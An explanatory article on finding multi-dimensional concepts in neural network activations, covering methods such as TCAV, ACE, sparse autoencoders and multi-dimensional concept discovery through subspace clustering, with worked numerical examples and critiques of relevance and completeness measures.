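# Finding multi-dimensional concepts in neural networks and making them understandable to people

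## What is a concept inside a neural network, and why might it need several dimensions?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of unlabeled numbers from the list before it. For a picture of a zebra, one layer of an image classifier may produce 2,048 numbers, none of them marked "stripes". Concept-based interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for patterns in these lists that stand for something a person could name, such as stripes, a wheel or a day of the week. Researchers call such a pattern a concept.

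Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of a concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, wrote that a precise one "is not easy" and listed desirable properties instead: the examples of a concept should mean something to people, look alike, and matter to the prediction. Much of the later work defines a concept geometrically, as a shape, usually a straight line, in the space of all the values a layer could produce. But some concepts do not fit on a line, and a search only for lines will either miss them or split them into pieces.

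### Activations, directions and subspaces

The list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for a given input is called its activation. Image models usually produce one list for each patch of the picture, and language models produce one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of graph paper, a list of three marks a point in a room, and a list of 2,048 marks a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the formulas for length and angle taught in school still work in it. It is called activation space, and it has one dimension for every neuron in the layer, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

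A direction is a line through the origin of that space. To find how far an activation lies along it, we compute a projection. We write the direction as a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, multiply it entry by entry with the activation, and add up the results. For the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. For the direction (−0.8, 0.6), it is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. These two directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so moving along one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. If a direction stands for stripes, the projection onto it measures how strongly the network has registered stripes in a picture.

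A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by adding up multiples of a few fixed directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and forty give a flat forty-dimensional region inside the larger space.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way of choosing directions from data. It finds the direction along which activations spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining spread, and so on. Keeping only the first two directions gives a flat picture of the activations. In *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, Janik and Sankaran (2022) used this method to build a tool that lets a user point an arrow across such a picture of an image classifier's activations and see the photographs that lie in that direction. They acknowledge that the picture is only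 an approximation, since it reduces a very large number of dimensions to two.

### Four definitions of a concept

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, order the geometric definitions of a concept from most to least restrictive.

In the simplest definition, a concept is a single neuron, one of the original axes of activation space. Single neurons are easy to inspect, but there is no particular reason for a network to keep one concept per neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that no operation in a language model's residual stream (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

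The next step is to let the axes rotate while keeping them at right angles to one another, as PCA does. Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, applied a method closely related to PCA to the image classifier Inception V3. They kept the directions at right angles to make the concepts as separable as possible. They also re-ranked the directions by their effect on the output, since the direction with the most spread may have little effect on the prediction.

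If we drop the requirement that concepts have directions at right angles to each other, each concept can have any direction. A dog's head and a dog's fur tend to appear together, and nothing in ordinary training forces a network to represent them at right angles. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) observed in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often get directions that are far from orthogonal.

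The most general of these definitions treats a concept as a subspace. A concept C is the span of d directions c₁, …, c_d, meaning all the points you can reach by adding multiples of them, and d can differ between concepts. When d = 1, the span comes from a single direction, so this definition also covers single-direction concepts.

Allowing concepts to have several dimensions can reduce the number of concepts a person has to look at. Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts they needed to cover half of the squared weights that a ResNet-50 image classifier uses to recognise a class. Averaged over ten classes, they needed 4.8 subspaces, compared with 146.7 single directions from PCA. But each subspace had about 44 dimensions on average. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 210 dimensions in all, which is more than the single directions took up. Having fewer concepts to look at only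 helps if each subspace represents one coherent concept.

### From labelled examples to factorised activations

The methods that led to this definition all described a concept by one direction. The earliest, from Kim and colleagues, is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in which the user supplies the concept. To test for stripes, the user collects striped pictures and random ones, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents stripes. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which moving the activation slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. Because any random set of pictures also produces a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5.

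TCAV can only test concepts that a user thinks of. Ghorbani and colleagues removed that limit with Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE). It cuts about 50 pictures of one class into segments at three levels of detail, runs each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, and gives each group a TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. A user choosing concepts to test could easily have left jerseys out. The researchers checked 50 of the training pictures and found jerseys in 48.

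*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, divides methods that need no labelled concepts into clustering, such as ACE, and matrix factorisation. One matrix factorisation method is invertible concept-based explanations (ICE), from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues' *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020). ACE discards segments that fit no cluster, so it is hard to tell how much information is lost. ICE stacks the activations of many patches into a table and approximates it by the product of two smaller tables. One lists a handful of directions, and the other lists how much of each direction every patch contains. Multiplying the two gives approximate activations, and feeding these through the rest of the network shows how much the approximation changes the prediction.

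Zhang and colleagues tried k-means clustering, PCA and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which lets directions add but not cancel. PCA preserved the predictions best, with NMF close behind, but they preferred NMF because people found its concepts easier to interpret. In the comparison above, Vielhaben and colleagues ran ICE with PCA, so the figure of 146.7 is not for the NMF version that ICE's inventors recommend.

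In CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also use NMF, applying it to crops of images. When a concept looks muddled, they take the 10% of crops that express it most strongly and factorise those again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. In their best-known example, a classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traces the mistake to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow tend to wear ski pants. Fel and colleagues warn that a concept that makes sense to people need not be one the model uses, so CRAFT separately measures how much each concept changes the output.

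### The linear representation hypothesis and sparse autoencoders

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that each concept has its own direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, though the evidence people usually mention first is older. In some language models, the vector from "king" to "queen" is nearly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", which suggests a direction for gender.

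The hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, networks represent all of their features as directions, so a single good counterexample refutes it. Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week. In the weak version, only some features are directions. This is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues complain that it hardly counts as a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

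Failing to find a direction for a concept does not show that it needs more dimensions, because researchers may be looking for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model that other researchers had trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white stone. When the researchers used "my stone" and "your stone" as the categories instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The representation was linear, but it encoded whose stone was on the square rather than the stone's color.

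The main tool that grew out of the hypothesis is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input by way of an internal code. In an SAE the code has many more entries than the activation has numbers, but only a few entries may differ from zero at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a standard form. For an activation x, the encoder multiplies by a learned table of weights and sets negative results to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

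x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, or atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights and the atoms to keep the squared error between x and x̂ small and z sparse.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms from a large supply of activations, without labelled examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) presented this as one of the method's main advantages. A person can then work out what an atom stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most, or by changing its strength and watching the output, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. For example, one atom in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up steered the model's text towards the bridge. But each atom is a single direction, so an SAE can only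 represent a two-dimensional concept by dividing it among several atoms, and its formula doesn't indicate which atoms belong together.

### The days of the week on a circle

The days of the week show what goes wrong with a single direction. If we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day k on a circle of radius 1 at the angle 2πk/7, neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart. Day k has coordinate cos(2πk/7) on the first axis and sin(2πk/7) on the second. The last column of the table gives each day's coordinate along an axis turned by 10 degrees from the first.

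| Day | k | First axis | Second axis | Axis turned by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.985 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.623 | 0.782 | 0.750 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.223 | 0.975 | −0.050 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.901 | 0.434 | −0.812 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.901 | −0.434 | −0.963 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.223 | −0.975 | −0.388 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.623 | −0.782 | 0.478 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.623 on the first axis, so that number can't distinguish them. The second axis separates them, with 0.782 for one and −0.782 for the other. Turning the first axis by 10 degrees gives all seven days different values, as the last column shows, so a single number can identify the day. But these values don't follow the order of the week. From highest to lowest, the days are Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

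A single axis also loses the arithmetic. In the plane, moving one day later is always a turn of 51.4 degrees. On the first axis, it is a drop of 0.377 from Monday to Tuesday, a drop of 0.846 from Tuesday to Wednesday, and a rise of 0.377 from Sunday to Monday. Choosing the axis with PCA doesn't help, because the seven points spread equally in every direction of the plane, so any one axis captures exactly half of that spread.

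Real models contain something close to this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular arrangements of the days of the week in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports angles of 44 to 60 degrees between consecutive days in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The circle is a curved shape, which the four steps of the ladder don't cover. A manifold is a curved shape of low dimension, such as a circle or a bent sheet, on which the activations for one concept lie. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) distinguishes the manifold from the smallest subspace that contains it. For example, one number, the angle, gives a position on the weekday circle, but the circle needs a two-dimensional subspace. A quantity that runs from low to high, like temperature, gives a curve,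 and a cyclical one gives a loop. Either can bend enough to need a subspace with many more dimensions. Below, a concept counts as multi-dimensional if the subspace it needs has two or more dimensions.

Flat subspaces are enough in some layers. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that when a layer feeds straight into a weighted sum, as the last hidden layer of many image classifiers does, the rest of the model can only use flat structure. Curvature can matter in earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from language models, uses affine subspaces, which are still flat but need not pass through the origin.

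A curve drawn through a few points is also easy to overinterpret. Bhalla and colleagues admit that the word "manifold" is partly convention and "partly hope". Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday activations in ordinary text sit in seven clusters with nothing in between, which makes them look more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. On that evidence, representing the weekdays still takes a plane, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything in the model.

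### Three separate questions

**Is the concept true to the model?** A direction or subspace can produce a convincing row of example pictures even if the model doesn't use it in its computation. Vielhaben and colleagues gave priority to finding concepts that are true to the model. They deliberately left out anything that would push their concepts towards familiar human ones, because doing so could make a model look more interpretable than it is.

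The Othello model looked non-linear until somebody described the concept differently, and a 44-dimensional subspace might represent one rich concept or several simple ones. To tell whether a concept needs several dimensions, we have to test whether it can be split into parts that work independently.

Vielhaben and colleagues concede that their concepts may confuse non-experts at first, since networks probably do not rely entirely on human-like features. A person can rank examples from least to most along a single direction, but not across a plane, let alone a subspace of 44 dimensions.

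## How are concept subspaces found by clustering activations?

The 44-dimensional subspaces in ResNet-50 came from Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), which Vielhaben and colleagues published in 2023. MCD sorts a network's activations into groups that each lie in one subspace, then finds a set of directions that spans each group. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) had already found subspaces the same way. The two methods differ mainly in what they compute from the subspaces.

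### From pictures to subspaces

The user first chooses pictures from one class or from the whole training set. A convolutional layer in an image classifier produces one activation for each location on a coarse grid, so a 14 × 14 grid gives 196 activations per picture. The method pools the activations from all the pictures, ignoring which picture and location each came from. The SSCCD experiments used 128 pictures and a 14 × 14 grid, which gave 25,088 activations, and kept 80% of them.

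Next, the method writes every activation as a combination of the others. In a plane through the origin, two points are enough to build any third, as long as the two don't lie on one line through the origin. Building the same point from outside the plane usually takes more ingredients. So if we look for the cheapest recipe for each activation, the ingredients should mostly come from its own subspace. For activation φᵢ the problem is

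minimise ‖rᵢ‖₁ subject to φᵢ = Φrᵢ and rᵢᵢ = 0

Φ is a table with all n activations as its columns, rᵢ is a list of n coefficients, and ‖rᵢ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Penalizing this sum pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero. The condition rᵢᵢ = 0 rules out the trivial answer of using the activation to reconstruct itself.

Real activations are noisy, so an exact match is too much to ask. Both methods use elastic net subspace clustering, a variant that allows an error but charges for it. Its standard form is

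minimise τ‖rᵢ‖₁ + ((1 − τ)/2)‖rᵢ‖₂² + (γ/2)‖φᵢ − Φrᵢ‖₂², again with rᵢᵢ = 0

Here γ sets how heavily errors are penalized, and τ divides the penalty on the coefficients between their absolute values and their squares. Vielhaben and colleagues set γ to 10 and found that results hardly changed for values between 5 and 50. SSCCD sets τ to 1, so only the absolute values are penalized. An activation that still needs large coefficients probably fits no subspace well. The method removes such outliers, using the 75th percentile as the cut-off, and solves the problem again for the remaining activations.

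The coefficients then become links between activations. If R is the table with all the lists rᵢ as its columns, the strength of the links is

W = |R| + |Rᵀ|

so two activations have a strong link if either one helps to build the other. Spectral clustering looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. It computes the Laplacian, which is a table with each activation's total link strength on the diagonal, minus W. The number of zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian equals the number of completely separate groups. In real data the groups are never completely separate, so a common rule is to sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and count how many come before the largest gap. The eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues give each activation new coordinates, in which strongly linked activations sit close together and an ordinary clustering algorithm can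 separate them.

Finally, the method runs PCA inside each cluster and keeps the leading directions as a basis for the concept. It keeps the components whose variance exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest variance, a rule that Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971. The usual software default is 5%. The dimension of a concept therefore depends partly on the fraction chosen. If the variances are 10, 4, 0.6 and 0.4, the 5% threshold is 0.5 and the concept gets three dimensions. At 10% it would get two.

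### An example with five points

The points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0) lie in a plane, and (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) lie on a line through the origin. The simplest ways to write each point exactly as a weighted sum of the others are as follows.

| Point | Cheapest combination of the others | Sum of absolute coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) − (0,1,0) | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | (1,1,0) − (1,0,0) | 2 |
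| (1,1,0) | (1,0,0) + (0,1,0) | 2 |
| (1,1,1) | 0.5 × (2,2,2) | 0.5 |
| (2,2,2) | 2 × (1,1,1) | 2 |

Each point is written as a combination of points from its own group only. Only (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) have a nonzero third coordinate, so each has to be written using the other, and the points in the plane can be written without either. Every pair in the plane gets a link of strength 2, the pair on the line gets 2.5, and all the other links are zero. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian are 0, 0, 5, 6 and 6. The largest gap comes after the second, so the rule correctly finds two clusters. PCA then finds two dimensions for the plane and one for the line.

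K-means, the standard clustering algorithm, groups these points differently. It chooses clusters to minimize the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster's average. That sum is 2.83 for the plane and the line. Moving (1,1,1) into the plane's cluster and leaving (2,2,2) by itself lowers it to 2.25, so k-means chooses that grouping. The point (1,1,1) is closer to (1,1,0) than to (2,2,2). But (2,2,2) is the same pattern as (1,1,1) at twice the strength, so a method for finding concepts should keep the two together.

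The mistake carries over to the PCA step. The four points in the first k-means cluster spread in all three dimensions, so the "concept" they define fills the whole space. The second cluster has no spread.

These five points lie exactly on a plane and a line. When activations are noisy, or the subspaces are at small angles to each other, a recipe can include points from the wrong group, which creates links between the groups.

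### Splitting a new activation into concept parts

Once it has the subspaces, MCD no longer needs the activations that it clustered. It takes a new activation φ and writes it as a sum

φ = φ¹ + φ² + … + φ^⊥

with one part in each concept's subspace and a last part in the orthogonal complement, which holds everything at right angles to all the concepts. To find the parts, we put all the basis vectors side by side in a square table and solve a system of linear equations.

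For the plane and the line above, take φ = (3,2,1). Only the line has a nonzero third coordinate, so the line part must be (1,1,1), which leaves (2,1,0) for the plane. The orthogonal complement contains only the zero vector here, since the plane and the line together span the space. Projecting φ onto each subspace separately gives a different answer, (3,2,0) and (2,2,2), which add up to (5,4,2) instead of φ.

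Splitting an activation among concepts is only useful if there is one way to do it. This requires that no concept's subspace contains a direction that we could also build from the other concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues make the weaker assumption that no two concepts share a direction, and report that their experiments never violated it. This assumption doesn't guarantee a unique split. For example, the lines through (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0) share no direction, but the activation (1,1,0) could belong entirely to the third line or be a sum of vectors from the first two.

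Even a unique split can be unstable. If we tilt the line in the example until it runs through (1,1,0.1), only about 4 degrees from the plane, the same activation φ = (3,2,1) splits into (10,10,1) and (−7,−8,0). These parts have lengths of 14.2 and 10.6, while φ has a length of 3.7. They are large because they mostly cancel, and we learn little from either about what is in the picture.

### Activation maps and prototypes

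The length of a part, ‖φˡ‖₂, measures how strongly an activation expresses concept l. In the first example, the length is 1.73 for the line and 2.24 for the plane. Computing the length at every location of a picture gives a small grid of values. MCD divides these values by the length of the longest activation in the picture, then interpolates the grid to the size of the picture. The result is a concept activation map, which shows where in the picture the concept is strong.

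For each concept, MCD scores every test picture by the highest value in its map for that concept, then shows the top few pictures and their maps as prototypes. MCD does not name the concepts. For the class "police van", Vielhaben and colleagues looked at the top three pictures for each of the five concepts and suggested that the concepts could be windows and livery, livery, blue lights, buildings, and tyres.

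The length does not give the position inside the subspace. On the circle of weekdays, all seven days are the same distance from the origin, so a map made this way would be equally strong for every day and could show that a weekday is present but not which one.

SSCCD measures the angle between the activation and the subspace, and a smaller angle means a stronger match. For (3,2,1), the angle is 15.5 degrees to the plane and 22.2 degrees to the line. Unlike the length of a part, the angle doesn't depend on how strong the activation is or on which other concepts the search has found. To decide whether a location expresses a concept, SSCCD uses the median angle of the activations in the original cluster as the threshold, so half of the activations that defined the concept fail the test.

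In the SSCCD paper, Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on photographs of celebrities and searched for concepts in pictures labelled "male". They found a chin, a nose and a hairline. They then divided the smallest angle in each picture by the threshold, so a value below 1 means the concept is active. Male faces averaged 0.95 for the chin, 0.99 for the nose and 0.98 for the hairline, and female faces averaged 0.99, 1.05 and 1.01. The researchers conclude that the nose and hair concepts are specific to men. Male faces scored lower on all three concepts, but only by 3% to 6% of the threshold, and a slightly different threshold would change which concepts count as active.

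### How different are two subspaces?

A method that finds five concepts may have found the same one twice. We can check by measuring the distance between their subspaces, usually with principal angles. The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors at right angles to the ones already chosen. This gives m angles, where m is the dimension of the smaller subspace.

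The Grassmann distance combines them. MCD uses a scaled version,

Δ = √((θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₘ²)/m)

which is a kind of average angle in radians. It is 0 when all the angles are zero and 1.57, or 90 degrees, when the subspaces are orthogonal. For the plane and the line in the example, there is one angle of 35.3 degrees, so Δ = 0.62. SSCCD left out the division by m, which makes distances between large subspaces bigger just because there are more angles to add up. Neither version is a complete test of whether two subspaces are the same: a line that lies inside a plane has a distance of 0 from it.

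Vielhaben and colleagues tested the distance on four classes of vehicle: beach wagons, pickups, tow trucks and trailer trucks. They extracted four concepts from each class and four more from all the classes together, then labelled the 20 concepts by eye. When they sorted the concepts by distance from the trailer truck's wheel concept, the other wheel concepts were close to it and the background concepts formed a separate group. The wheel concepts also picked out wheels on vehicles from the other classes. Because the search had run separately on each class, this is decent evidence that it finds some structure in the network and not just in one set of pictures.

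### Other ways to do the clustering

MCD's two stages are independent, so we can replace the clustering and keep the rest. Vielhaben and colleagues compare three alternatives.

Replacing sparse subspace clustering with k-means still gives concepts that have several dimensions and can lie at any angle. But k-means groups activations by distance, whether or not they lie in the same flat subspace. As in the five-point example, its concepts tend to be too large, averaging about 75 dimensions. They also lie closer together, at a mean distance of 0.83 compared with 1.19 for sparse subspace clustering.

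Running PCA on all the activations at once, as in the PCA version of ICE, removes the clustering step and gives one-dimensional concepts. The SSCCD paper shows that this can work poorly when the pictures in a class vary a lot. In pictures of basketball games, sparse subspace clustering found concepts for shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls, plus a fifth that never became active on the test pictures. PCA gave blurrier concepts and had none for the ball. It did better on golden retrievers, which look more alike, but still used two separate directions for the nose. The researchers judged these results by inspecting the maps themselves.

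The last variant keeps the subspaces from sparse subspace clustering and forces them to be orthogonal. It first picks the subspace that covers most of the classifier's weights for the class. Then it repeatedly rotates the remaining subspaces to be at right angles to those already chosen, and adds the one that covers most of what is left. This simplifies the calculations but changes the concepts. In the five-point example, if we keep the plane, the line must turn to point along (0,0,1). The point (1,1,1), which used to lie entirely on the line, now has a longer part in the plane (1.41) than on the line (1). Forcing orthogonality distorts naturally similar concepts in the same way.

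### Where the method runs into trouble

The number of clusters is the hardest choice. On the class "police van", the eigenvalue rule found only two concepts in the image classifier VGG16, so the researchers usually set the number to five by hand. With five, they found a concept for emergency lights in ResNet-50 but not in VGG16, where it appeared only when they allowed more than five. This second result, reported in their appendix, weakens their suggestion that the two networks use different strategies. Raising the number also splits existing concepts into finer ones, so there may be no correct number, only different levels of detail. MCD often adds concepts until they cover half of the classifier's squared weights, which is a sensible stopping rule but doesn't show that the clusters are right.

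Computation is another limit. Comparing 20,000 activations with each other involves 400 million possible coefficients, even if nearly all of them end up as zero. Vielhaben and colleagues chose the elastic net because it both scales to large samples and tolerates noise. The original form of sparse subspace clustering doesn't scale, and orthogonal matching pursuit, a faster alternative, doesn't tolerate noise. Removing outliers can also remove rare concepts, since a concept with few examples can look like noise.

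While learning the subspaces, MCD puts every activation that passes the outlier test into exactly one cluster. But a single patch can show both a wheel and a strip of livery, and its activation may then be a sum of two concepts that lies in neither subspace. MCD allows for such sums when it splits a new activation, but not when it learns the subspaces.

### Attempts to extend the method

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024), by some of the same researchers, treats a concept as a manifold of any shape instead of a flat subspace. Its method, non-linear MCD (NLMCD), first compresses the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then applies HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance. An activation can belong to several concepts to different degrees, or to none.

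They compared the methods on four vision transformers, image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. Neighbouring layers should have similar concepts, so they counted how often the layer most similar to a given one was its neighbour. On the token that summarises the whole picture, this was true for 75% to 100% of layers with NLMCD, 50% to 91% with k-means, and only 16% to 33% with MCD. On the patches, MCD did much better, at 70% to 90%. The test measures how well concepts serve to compare layers, and MCD had to use the number of clusters that NLMCD had found. Still, MCD scored below k-means on the summary token in all four models, which suggests that flat subspaces describe that token poorly in these layers.

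NLMCD is flexible, but it leaves many activations unclustered. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) report that in vision models it typically assigns only about 20% of activations to clusters and treats the rest as noise. They also applied it to language models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families, where median coverage was 45%, falling from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. But the clusters were less well separated than in vision models. The clustering step limited them to around 100,000 tokens per layer, and they used the concepts to compare models rather than to explain any one of them.

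The most direct attempt to extend MCD beyond image classifiers is an unpublished set of slides with preliminary results, *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026). Puścian applies MCD to SigLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space. The two networks don't interact while processing their inputs, so he searches for concepts in each separately and compares them afterwards. On the image side, he clusters 5,000 patch activations into six concepts.

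Some of the image concepts look convincing. In one picture, three concepts cover a dog, the ground and a ball, and in another, one covers a dog and another its leash. But for an excavator, large positive and negative contributions cancel without marking out the vehicle, and one text example shows no visible pattern. Puścian also measured whether image and text concepts become active together on matching pictures and captions. The correlation was 0.86 for clothing and 0.36 for people, but −0.24 for animals, −0.35 for scenes and −0.47 for vehicles. In the categories with negative values, the image concept tended to be weaker when the text concept was stronger, so the two are unlikely to be the same concept.

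The slides also describe MCD as assuming that subspaces are orthogonal, and give each concept's part of an activation as the activation's projection onto that concept's subspace. The original method doesn't assume orthogonality, and sparse subspace clustering doesn't enforce it. When subspaces are not orthogonal, the projections count their overlap more than once, as they did for (3,2,1). Puścian lists noise in the patch activations and entangled concepts among the open problems, and asks whether concepts have to be linear subspaces.

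## How much of a prediction do the subspaces account for?

MCD splits an activation into one part for each concept and a remainder in the orthogonal complement of the concept subspaces. Many image classifiers compute the score for a class as a weighted sum of the activation in the last hidden layer, so splitting that activation also splits the score. The contributions of all the parts add up to the prediction, a property Vielhaben and colleagues call completeness. They also measure how much of the classifier's weights the concepts cover. Both results are easy to overinterpret.

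### Dividing the class score

After the last convolutional layer, the network averages the activations from all locations into a single activation φ for the whole picture. Each class has a list of weights w and a constant b. The score for the class is φ·w + b, where φ·w means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If we replace φ by the sum of its parts, we get

φ·w = φ¹·w + φ²·w + … + φ^⊥·w

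Each term on the right is the relevance of one concept, rˡ = φˡ·w. A concept raises the score if its relevance is positive and lowers it if negative. The relevances add up exactly to the score, apart from the constant b, which belongs to no concept.

Averaging doesn't change any of this, so we can also compute the relevance at each location and then average. Enlarging the grid of local relevances to the size of the picture gives a relevance heatmap. An activation map shows where a concept is present, while a relevance heatmap shows where its presence counts for or against the class. The two overlap only partly. Vielhaben and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.45 between the activation maps and the positive parts of the heatmaps for ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 with newer weights.

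The sum is exact only for a layer followed entirely by linear steps, such as the last hidden layer of a ResNet, an Inception model or a Swin transformer (a vision transformer that averages over patches). For earlier layers, Vielhaben and colleagues suggest replacing the rest of the model with a local linear approximation, which makes the sum approximate too. The sum applies to the class score, not to the probability that the classifier computes from it.

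### An example in four dimensions

Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the axes of a four-dimensional activation space. Concept C₁ is the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂, and concept C₂ is the line through e₂ + e₃. Together they span e₁, e₂ and e₃, so their orthogonal complement is the e₄ axis. For the activation φ = (2,3,1,1), with weights w = (1,1,2,1) and b = 0, the score is 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8.

Only C₂ can supply the third coordinate, so its part must be (0,1,1,0). That leaves (2,2,0,0) for C₁ and (0,0,0,1) for the complement. The table compares this split with projecting φ onto each subspace separately.

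| | Part of φ | Relevance | Separate projection | Its product with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | (2,2,0,0) | 4 | (2,3,0,0) | 5 |
| C₂ | (0,1,1,0) | 3 | (0,2,2,0) | 6 |
| Complement | (0,0,0,1) | 1 | (0,0,0,1) | 1 |
| Sum | (2,3,1,1) | 8 | (2,5,2,1) | 12 |

The separate projections add up to 12, though the score is 8, because C₁ and C₂ are not orthogonal and both projections include some of the second coordinate. They also reverse the ranking, making C₂ look more important than C₁. Puścian, whose slides use separate projections, notes that the sum equals the score only when the subspaces are orthogonal and span the whole space.

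The relevance of a concept also depends on which other concepts the search has found. If it had found only C₁, the complement would consist of the third and fourth axes. C₁ would have a relevance of 5 and the complement 3, which again add up to 8. Finding C₂ lowers the relevance of C₁ from 5 to 4, even though C₁, the picture and the classifier stay the same.

### The completeness score

The relevances describe one picture at a time. To describe a class as a whole, Vielhaben and colleagues split the weight vector w instead of the activation, and define

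η = 1 − |w^⊥|²/|w|²

where w^⊥ is the part of w in the orthogonal complement. This is the fraction of the squared length of w that lies in the span of the concepts. In the example, |w|² = 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7 and |w^⊥|² = 1, so η = 6/7, or about 0.86.

Dividing η among the concepts is harder. Splitting w in the same way as φ gives (1,−1,0,0) for C₁ and (0,2,2,0) for C₂, with squared lengths of 2 and 8. The second is larger than the squared length of the whole vector, which is 7. When the subspaces are orthogonal, the squared lengths add up to |w|², and each concept's share is well defined. For other subspaces, Vielhaben and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on |w|² that depend on the principal angles between the concepts, but these bounds can fail. The only principal angle between C₁ and C₂ is 45 degrees, which makes both bounds about 16.7 instead of 7. They fail here because the two parts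 of w are at 120 degrees to each other, and principal angles never exceed 90.

A more basic limit is that η depends only on the weights, not on any data. The activation (0,0,0,5) has a score of 5, all from the complement, and (2,3,1,0) has a score of 7, none of it from the complement, but η is the same for both. Vielhaben and colleagues' main example, a picture of a police van, shows the same mismatch in a real model. The five concepts cover half of the squared weights for the class, and the complement covers the other half. For this picture, all five concepts raise the score and the complement lowers it.

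If a classifier turns scores into probabilities with softmax, the standard formula, its weights are partly arbitrary because softmax uses only the differences between class scores. If we add (0,0,0,3) to the weights of every class, each score for φ rises by 3 and the probabilities stay the same, but η for the class in the example drops from 0.86 to 6/22, or 0.27. Subtracting the average weight vector of the classes from each class's weights before computing η would remove this ambiguity.

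### Measuring completeness by accuracy

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, had already proposed a completeness score based on what a model can still predict from its concepts. They describe each concept by a direction and measure how closely each patch matches it, setting weak matches to zero. Then they train a small network, with 500 hidden units, to turn these concept scores back into activations, and feed the results through the rest of the original model. The completeness score is

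(accuracy from the concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time, or 70% of the time when it uses only the concepts, and chance accuracy is 10%. The score is then (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 0.8. Subtracting chance accuracy makes the score 0 when the concepts are useless.

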